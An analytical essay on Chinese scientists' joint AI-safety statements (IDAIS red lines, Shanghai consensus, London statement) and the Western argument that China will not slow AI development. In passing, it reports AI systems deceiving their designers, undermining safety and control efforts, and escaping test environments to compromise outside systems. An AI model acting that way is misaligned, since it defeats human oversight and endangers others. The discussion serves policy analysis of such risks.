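# Chinese Scientists' AI Safety Statements and the Western Debate over Whether China Takes AI Risk Seriously

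## The claim that China will not take AI risk seriously

Since October 2023, leading Chinese computer scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some of the statements name red lines, which are behaviours or capabilities that the signatories say no AI system should have. The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists that each end in a signed statement. These meetings are a form of Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments. The statements and the dispute about them often refer to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control. Loss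 of control is when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system.

Western writers cite the statements against one argument in particular, which holds that American caution is pointless because China will not be cautious. The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reported hearing it often in conversations about AI safety, and set it out in four steps:

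1. America must slow its AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

Many of the people who defended American strategy to Thompson on these grounds began by admitting that they were not China experts. He spent two weeks questioning a dozen China experts.

One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him that the prisoner's dilemma in the argument is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead. Sheehan was less convinced by an idea often used to support step 2, that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and can knock out its rival's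 cyber and nuclear forces. He said nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept. If they are right, America could fall somewhat behind without being ruined, and step 2 is much weaker. The joint statements Chinese scientists have signed are relevant to step 3, but not to this question.

Step 3 has two meanings, and speakers switch between them. It can mean that China will not slow down first or on its own, or that China would not slow down even if America also did so under terms both could verify. The conclusion follows only from the second, stronger meaning. If China would slow down in return for an American slowdown, the first two steps do not rule out the two countries slowing down together.

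### From the pause letter to the White House

The argument reached a wide audience in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people had signed it when Fox Business published *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. Ackman, a hedge fund manager, tweeted that a pause "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up" and compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project while the Nazis worked on a bomb. Business Insider's *Bill Ackman warns pausing AI development will help the 'bad guys'* (2023) quoted a second tweet that comes close to Thompson's four steps, though Ackman did not name China. "In a sane world, we would slow development" until AI was safe, he wrote, but "we can't trust what our enemies will do with AI".

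Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). In the same interview he said that worries about AI might be understated, and he wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails. Both Ackman and Schmidt thought the danger was real and still opposed stopping, and a Chinese scientist or official could reason the same way.

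The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reached the same policy from the opposite premise. He dismissed the idea that AI might want to kill anyone, and wrote in a June 2023 essay, quoted on Wladawsky-Berger's (2023) blog, that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reports his description, a month later, of two conversations he could have with the same official in Washington. In one, the government wanted to hurt the technology companies. Once he mentioned China, it was "a completely different conversation", and the official wanted those companies to win. Andreessen invests in such companies and stood to gain from the second conversation, but his account shows why the China argument spread. It works equally well on listeners who accept step 1 and on those who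 have never worried about loss of control.

None of these three men made a claim about what Chinese scientists believe. The fullest early statement of that charge came in May 2023, in Drexel and Kelley's Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). The two researchers, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China". They said that Chinese censorship causes "disaster amnesia" by keeping disasters out of the news, so the public forgets them and cannot press for reform. They added that a country trying to overtake a leader tends to take more risks than the leader, and that Chinese officials hide bad news to protect their careers, as with the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the first weeks of COVID-19. They also cited an Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents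 thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that Beijing had been more willing than Washington to regulate AI. They replied that much of Beijing's legislation is meant to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western firms, and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

Drexel and Kelley make a strong case about how Chinese officials have handled disasters, but a much weaker one about the people who build AI. The Ipsos figures compare the general public of each country. For American experts, they cite surveys of engineers and Geoffrey Hinton, the eminent computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI. For China, they offer little more than a remark by the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee about the government's tolerance of risk. If Hinton's warning is a sign that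 America takes the danger seriously, a warning from an equally eminent Chinese scientist ought to count as a sign that China does too. Drexel and Kelley could not have considered the IDAIS statements, since the first came out five months later. They wanted more American safety work, global safety standards and tighter limits on the flow of research to China, and did not conclude that America should race.

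By 2026 the argument had moved from investors and think tanks to the people who run American policy. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He went further at an event in September, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if it wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

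When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace in 2026, officials objected that the United States could lose its edge. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump said he worried about ceding that edge, and that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He did want independent auditors and more openness from developers.

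The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* states the stronger meaning of step 3 most plainly. The editorial, which opposes a moratorium on building data centres, says, "Any American slowdown would not be reciprocated". In support, it notes that Beijing has made AI dominance a national objective and ties civilian AI to its military. This is good evidence that China will not stop unprompted, but it does not settle how China would respond to an offer.

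Some people in China have the same distrust of the United States. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thought American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running".

American officials who say China will not hold back have meanwhile been negotiating with it. Bessent told Axios that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, although the administration had "flatly rejected" a slowdown (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). By November the two governments had agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (Lawder and Freifeld, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,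 2026). Such a channel would make little sense if he thought Beijing saw no danger at all, so his working position seems to be that Beijing sees some of the risk and will compete regardless.

Trump made a cruder version of the claim. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails" but would not accept "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Even Drexel and Kelley had acknowledged in 2023 that China regulates AI, though they objected to the purpose of the rules.

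### Why a Chinese warning surprises

A warning from a Chinese scientist is counter-stereotypical evidence, meaning testimony that surprises because it comes from someone who was expected to say the opposite. In 2022 about nine in ten American adults regarded China as a competitor or an enemy, according to CNAS (2022), and Americans who had absorbed the essays and speeches above would expect a Chinese AI researcher to dismiss the danger. A sceptic can attribute an American industry critic's warning that AI could kill millions to temperament or politics. A senior computer scientist in Beijing, whose country has made AI leadership a national goal, has fewer obvious reasons to give the same warning, and the simplest explanation is that he believes it. But a listener who suspects that Chinese scientists gain something by signing such warnings, or that their government wants them to sign, has no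 reason to be surprised and learns little from the signature.

### Three claims that come apart

"China takes AI risk seriously" is too vague to test because it can mean that Chinese scientists see the risk (scientists' concern), that China's leaders see it (official concern), or that China would limit its own AI development because of it (restraint). Scientists could see the risk even if the leaders don't, and the leaders could see it without being willing to limit development.

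Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment give some reason to distinguish Chinese scientists' views on AI risk from those of China's leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI researchers and companies viewed and discussed safety. Two years later, Sheehan told Thompson that American safety advocates had long been drawn to the conclusion that human-level AI is near and interpreted each new incident accordingly, but that China's political leadership had not. He said the leadership sees AI chiefly as a tool for improving many industries.

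The American examples of Schmidt and Ackman in 2023 are enough to show that concern about AI risk does not always lead to restraint. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the same problem among governments. Experts at conference after conference agree on the dangers and sign declarations, but their countries go back to competing as soon as the panels end.

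The four-step argument depends only on the claim that China will not show restraint, but much of its persuasive power comes from the claim that China does not care about AI risk. The signatures can greatly weaken the claim about concern without refuting step 3.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far the same signatures can support each claim. It uses Bayes' rule, by which evidence should change a belief according to how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

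Suppose a reader is 30% confident that eminent Chinese AI scientists are worried about catastrophe, and that such scientists would sign a joint warning with 80% probability if they were worried and 5% probability if they were not. In 1,000 imagined cases, the scientists are worried in 300 and sign in 240 of those. They are not worried in the other 700 and sign in 35 of those. The scientists are therefore worried in 240 of the 275 cases in which they sign, so seeing the signatures should raise the reader's confidence from 30% to about 87%.

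The 80% figure can also be used for official concern, but 5% is too low. Leaders who care nothing about catastrophic AI might well let professors attend a Track II meeting that commits the state to nothing, so the example uses 50% as the chance of signatures under indifferent leaders. For restraint, the example raises the corresponding figure to 60%, because a government determined to race loses little when its scientists call for caution.

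| Claim | Chance of signatures if true | Chance of signatures if false | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' concern | 80% | 5% | 30% | about 87% |
| Official concern | 80% | 50% | 30% | about 41% |
| Restraint | 80% | 60% | 10% | about 13% |

*All figures invented for illustration.*

The final figure for restraint is low because the signatures are weak evidence of it, not because the starting figure was low. The signatures are sixteen times as likely if the scientists are worried as if they are not, but only a third more likely if China would restrain itself than if it would not. A reader who began with a 30% chance of restraint would still reach only about 36%.

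A sceptic who thinks that unworried scientists would often sign anyway, for prestige or to please Beijing, would dispute the table's 5%. If that figure were 40%, belief in the scientists' concern would rise from 30% to only about 46%. A reader also cannot apply the factor of sixteen again each time the same people sign another text. A scientist who has signed once will probably sign again, worried or not, so a new signatory is stronger evidence than a repeated one.

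Changing the bottom row much would take a different kind of evidence, one that a government bent on racing would almost never produce. An example would be an order from Beijing holding back a Chinese company's strongest model on safety grounds. If a government willing to restrain itself had a 20% chance of issuing such an order, and an unwilling one had a 1% chance, seeing the order would raise the 10% to about 69%.

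## What the joint statements say and who signed them

The first warnings that Chinese scientists signed were Western ones. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. In May 2023 Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua University professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

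*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* went much further than that short text, which doesn't say what anyone should do about the danger. Twenty-five researchers published the paper in *Science* in May 2024, after circulating a draft the previous October. Four of them worked at Chinese universities: Ya-Qin Zhang, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. The group asked technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a figure that also appears in the IDAIS statements. Co-authoring a paper is also a greater commitment than signing an open letter, because an author answers for the whole argument.

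### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The IDAIS meetings began at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four professors convened the first one: Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio from Montreal and Stuart Russell from Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research group, organised the event with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, as its staff reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Some later accounts mistakenly place the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at the start of November.

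Chinese scientists made up half of the dialogues' conveners from the beginning, which makes it less likely that Western campaigners set up the dialogues and only then recruited Chinese scientists.

The signatories told governments and developers that countries must work together on making AI safe and on governing it, because unchecked development of the most advanced systems could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 of them. Four came from Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute.

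### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 and produced the most specific of the statements. BAAI hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded and which has supported the dialogues since. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the premise that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories traced those risks to misuse and to loss of control, and expected both to grow as machines approached or passed human intelligence. They then set out five red lines, and described the list as incomplete:

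- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapon development: a system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons.
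- Cyberattacks: a system must not have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: a system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit developers from building a system that could do these things, even if it never does. The line on power seeking covers only what a system does, and its use of "unduly" means someone has to decide how much influence is too much.

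The replication line requires people both to approve the work and to take part in it. A company would cross the line if it approved an AI's plan to build its own successor and then left the AI to do it alone, but not if its engineers also took part. The signatories therefore left room for AI to help with AI research, which has great commercial interest. The other four lines depend on the line on deception, since no test can show that a system is safe if the system can reliably mislead the people testing it.

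The text has no figure for a "serious" loss or a "substantial" increase. The signatories acknowledged this and asked for ways to measure each red line before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing it.

The signatories asked governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would then adopt common requirements, and a country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met them. The signatories also proposed multilateral institutions with enforcement powers. Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines.

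The audit clause is the most demanding of these. The Chinese signatories endorsed outside inspection of China's AI rules, with a trade penalty if they fail. The clause would also apply to the United States, and neither government seems likely to accept it soon.

The signatories also asked developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety. Some of them have asked for less when speaking for themselves. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that Zhang Hongjiang called later that month for "at least 10 or 15%". He pointed out that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their research costs on safety. Ya-Qin Zhang had also called for a minimum share below a third. Concordia AI still thought it promising that the two men had publicly taken a potentially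 controversial position.

Concordia AI highlighted two of the 24 signatories. Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers, and Li Hang is head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, so their signatures were more newsworthy than Yao's. The text did not bind either company. Concordia AI also counted British government officials among the signatories, but IDAIS's list includes none.

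On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, presented the red lines and discussed existential risk. FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". It did not give any official's name, rank or ministry, and organisers have an incentive to report that their meeting went well. The only executive it named was Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. Drexel and Kelley had used his remark about Beijing's tolerance of risk a year earlier. Lee attended the meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

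### Venice and the problem of enforcement

The Beijing text left much unsettled about who would check that developers respected the lines. The scientists discussed this at their third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024 and hosted by the Safe AI Forum with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. They called AI safety a "global public good", an economists' term for something that benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

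The first, on emergency preparedness, would have each state give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together, and the authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, agreeing on tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and drawing up contingency plans.

The second is a safety assurance framework. Before deploying a model that exceeded a set level of capability, a developer would have to present a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community the model was safe. Outside auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Models well short of a red line would need only limited testing. If a model passed an early-warning threshold, states could also block further training until independent experts approved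 its safety case.

The third proposal is that governments and philanthropists around the world fund research on verification, so that states can check developers' safety claims and, eventually, each other's. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

This third proposal bears most directly on the argument that America cannot slow down because China will not. In Venice, Chinese scientists asked for tools to let each country check that the other was keeping to a joint slowdown. They also wanted states, in the longer term, to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". The Beijing signatories had similarly asked for audits, which they expected to prevent the development of systems that breached the red lines. Both texts are requests from scientists to governments, and the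 Chinese government did not sign either one.

Futurism, an American technology site, complained that the statement was "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about. The complaint is fair, because the signatories covered loss of control and malicious use in one sentence and devoted the rest of the text to institutions. The statement therefore offers little to persuade a reader who doubts the danger.

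After the Venice dialogue, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders of the series, claimed that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a credible reference when writing their policies and regulations. FAR.AI published the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* without an example of such a policy.

### Shanghai and deception

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum's partners were the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The signatories concentrated on deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. In March 2024 they had treated it as something to forbid in advance, but now they wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and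 case studies.

According to IDAIS, the Shanghai signatories called on governments to require safety assurances from developers, including rigorous testing and monitoring before and after a model's release. They called on the international community to set verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards, and on researchers to work on systems that are "safe by design", so that developers would not have to add safety to a finished model. Most of this repeats the Venice statement in shorter form, but the evidence had changed, and so had the kind of claim that Chinese scientists were endorsing. Those who signed in Beijing could regard loss of control as a remote possibility worth guarding against, while the Shanghai signatories agreed that an early form of the problem already existed.

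The scientists again took their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom the organisers did not name this time. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the text the "Shanghai Consensus" and says the scientists signed it on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. Geoffrey Hinton, who had also signed in Beijing and Venice, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese government officials as well.

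### A call for prohibition

None of the IDAIS statements calls for a general pause. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, goes further than any of them. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the Chinese signatories.

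This is the most relevant signature either man has given on the question of restraint, because it endorses stopping a whole line of research and not just the systems that would cross a red line. But a scientist who thinks superintelligence is decades away gives up nothing in the meantime by signing, and the text does not specify who would enforce the ban or how one country would know that another was keeping to it. The longer Venice statement makes less dramatic demands and gives much more detail on how to meet them.

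### London's turn to outside attackers

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The participants discussed a new subject, AI-enabled attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text of the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation.

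The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that the best AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and noted that AI systems now outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. They mainly recommended that states "recognise the common threat" and commit to preventing it, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the work.

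Rival governments can agree on preventing non-state actors from misusing AI far more easily than on limits to their own laboratories. A terrorist group with a capable model threatens both Beijing and Washington, and neither loses ground to the other by stopping it. A ban on self-improving systems would restrict the strongest developers, set the leading country back more than the one behind, and require each to trust or inspect the other. The London statement's definition of the threat leaves out these harder issues. The English version defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The Chinese version defines them slightly differently, as actors operating without government authorisation. Both definitions exclude hackers who work for a government.

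Signing the London statement is therefore weaker evidence than signing the Beijing one that Chinese scientists fear loss of control, and it is even weaker evidence of restraint. An official who sees AI as an ordinary tool and intends to race could accept most of the London text.

The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted this "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They stressed that such delays matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall these models after release. Many of China's leading developers publish their models this way, so the proposal would burden Chinese companies. The signatories also recommended removing dangerous biological material from the training data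 of open-weight models, while conceding that this would only slow the spread of the knowledge.

The change of subject may have had reasons beyond diplomatic convenience. By April 2026, cyberattacks were the danger with the most evidence, so scientists who had promised in Beijing to keep revising their list had reason to start with them. They kept loss of control but moved it to the end of the text, where they wrote that the current trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about it.

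The Beijing signatories had ruled out any system able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The London statement, which does not use the phrase "red line", describes systems that can execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. By then, some models had come close to the Beijing red line and may have crossed it. The London statement proposes managing such models through access controls, testing and delayed release, whereas a literal reading of the Beijing text would suggest withdrawing them.

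The English and Chinese versions of the London text also differ in minor ways. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

Six months later, a larger group of about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. In some of the incidents that prompted the letter, models had escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) names no Chinese signatories, so it does not add to the evidence about China.

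### The Chinese signatories

Across the first four IDAIS meetings, 25 people from Chinese universities, institutes and companies signed at least one statement. The table counts them by institution, so it leaves out Chinese researchers who work abroad.

| Meeting | Signatories | From Chinese institutions | Of these, signing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
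| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 9 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 4 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 8 |

*Counted from IDAIS's lists for each meeting. The Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, whom another IDAIS list and Futurism both include.*

The last column matters most for anyone using the signatures as evidence. New Chinese signatories have continued to join, but in small numbers, and the same handful of senior people have signed repeatedly.

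Andrew Yao, the most eminent of them, is China's only Turing Award winner. He spent much of his career at American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004, where he is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the College of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that both men signed again in London.

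Xue Lan and Fu Ying bring political connections more than technical knowledge. Xue is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and directs the university's institute for international AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who founded Tsinghua's security studies centre, CISS. Both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. They and Yao are also prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

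Zeng Yi has the longest record of public warnings. He has a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He told the UN Security Council, in a briefing quoted by MIRI, that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He signed the first three IDAIS statements but is not on the Shanghai list of signatories.

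His absence probably means little, because the signatories change with the host. Three leaders of BAAI signed when BAAI hosted in Beijing, but nobody from BAAI signed in Shanghai, where researchers from the two host institutes signed instead. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory. He does, however, sit with Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international effort to agree on priorities for safety research.

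The same few people therefore appear on several documents, and several of them share an employer. Six of the 25, not counting Fu, hold posts at Tsinghua. A Western reader who sees Chinese names on five or six texts could easily overestimate how many Chinese scientists have signed such statements.

No serving Chinese government official appears on the first four lists. The signatories closest to government are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai and work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The academy helps write China's technical standards, so these two may have more influence on what companies have to do than some better-known signatories.

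Few people from AI companies signed. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed only in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Nobody on the four lists represents DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot AI, which are among China's most important developers. American companies are just as poorly represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but no one signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anyone who takes the missing Chinese companies as a sign that China's industry does not care about the risk ought to draw the same conclusion about American industry.

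## The reading that the statements refute the claim

Writers who use the signatures to rebut the claim about China rely less on the number of signatories than on their standing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Several of China's most eminent AI scientists have signed warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The Chinese government takes advice from these scientists.
3. Official Chinese language on AI has moved closer to theirs.
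4. China and the United States can therefore cooperate against the danger.

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, states in its summary that China's government and AI researchers know the risks and are working on them, and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible".

Three documents make the case more fully. Matt Sheehan, whom Thompson later interviewed, wrote the most careful one, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), for the Carnegie Endowment. He saw "mounting evidence" that China shares the Western concern about extreme risks. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, wrote a more combative essay for Time in August 2025, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reprints its opening. The third is MIRI's memo of promising signals, which has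 versions from April, July and October 2026.

| Document | Joint statements cited | Claim supported | Policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, August 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*; the first two IDAIS statements; the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed in November 2023 | Scientists' concern, firmly; official concern, tentatively | Narrow technical exchanges on shared risks |
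| Tse, August 2025 | None in the opening, which relies on what the state has done | Official concern | America should take safety seriously too, and resume talks with China |
| MIRI, October 2026 | The 2023 pause letter; the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*; the Bletchley Declaration | Official concern, and a wish to coordinate | Coordination with China, by implication |

MIRI does not mention the IDAIS statements, although it quotes or names Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have all signed them. It presents its quotations as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". This is the closest any of the three sources comes to claiming restraint, but people can want to coordinate without being willing to hold back.

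### From the signature to the adviser

Sheehan began by observing that, for most of the five years before he wrote, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers worried about extreme risks from AI, so anyone could assume they did not. The joint statements made that assumption untenable for at least a few senior people. Sheehan gave most weight to Yao, whom he called perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Graduates of the highly selective course Yao created at Tsinghua have founded leading AI companies.

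Sheehan's best evidence of concern is a 2021 paper rather than a joint statement. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directs a major AI laboratory, co-authored it. He and his colleagues described how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, might improve itself until it far surpassed human beings. They wrote that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The paper came out two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues cannot have prompted it. When Sheehan wrote, Gao was also the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body.

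But at the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. A signature doesn't show whether a scientist who fears AGI expects it within a few years or much later, and only those who expect it soon have a strong reason to advise their government to slow down now.

A signature also doesn't show whether officials listen to the signer. Sheehan addressed this by comparing the two political systems. Technology executives dominate American debates on AI policy, but Chinese executives are less interested in shaping public debate and less able to do so. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies instead. Xue Lan, for example, chaired the expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that AI should always remain under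 human control.

This is good evidence that the scientists have access to officials. Showing influence would require more, such as a case in which officials changed their plans because their scientific advisers objected. Sheehan did not offer one, and such cases would be hard to find because the officials deliberate in private.

### From the adviser to official language

Sheehan's main evidence that the concern reached the top leadership is the repeated use of language about keeping AI under human control. Xue's committee used this language in 2021, and it reappeared in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping introduced. Sheehan read this as the leadership adopting a principle previously held by one ministry's advisers.

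The dates support a link between the advisers and the leadership, but not the idea that the joint statements changed Beijing's position. The phrase was in an official document two years before the first IDAIS meeting, and Xi's initiative appeared in the same month as that meeting, which left almost no time for one to affect the other. Perhaps the same people shaped both. Whether the statements changed Beijing's position hardly matters for rebutting the claim about China, since a leadership that was already concerned refutes it just as well. It matters much more to anyone who wants to change Chinese policy through further dialogues.

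Sheehan was cautious about treating such language as proof. He noted that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on China, which had "plenty of other reasons to attend" the summit, including a fear that other countries would shut it out of international rule-making. MIRI lists the declaration as a promising signal without those caveats.

Sheehan took the same care with a call for AI safety oversight that the Party leadership issued in July 2024. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official text that promises AI *anquan* may refer to censorship, hacking or AI systems escaping human control. The call came after items on food, drugs and biological hazards in a passage about disasters and public safety, while the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership meant large-scale dangers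 to the public, but that the official explanations gave "mixed signals" about which ones.

The Economist made a stronger claim about the same text, calling it Xi's clearest sign yet that he took "the doomers' concerns seriously". MIRI quoted that judgement in the April version of its memo. By July, it had dropped the quotation and added a speech in which Xi himself spoke of preventing loss of control, which is better evidence than a magazine's interpretation of a Party document. In the July version, MIRI called the speech a warning "that AI could escape human control". It removed that description in the October version, leaving readers to judge Xi's words for themselves.

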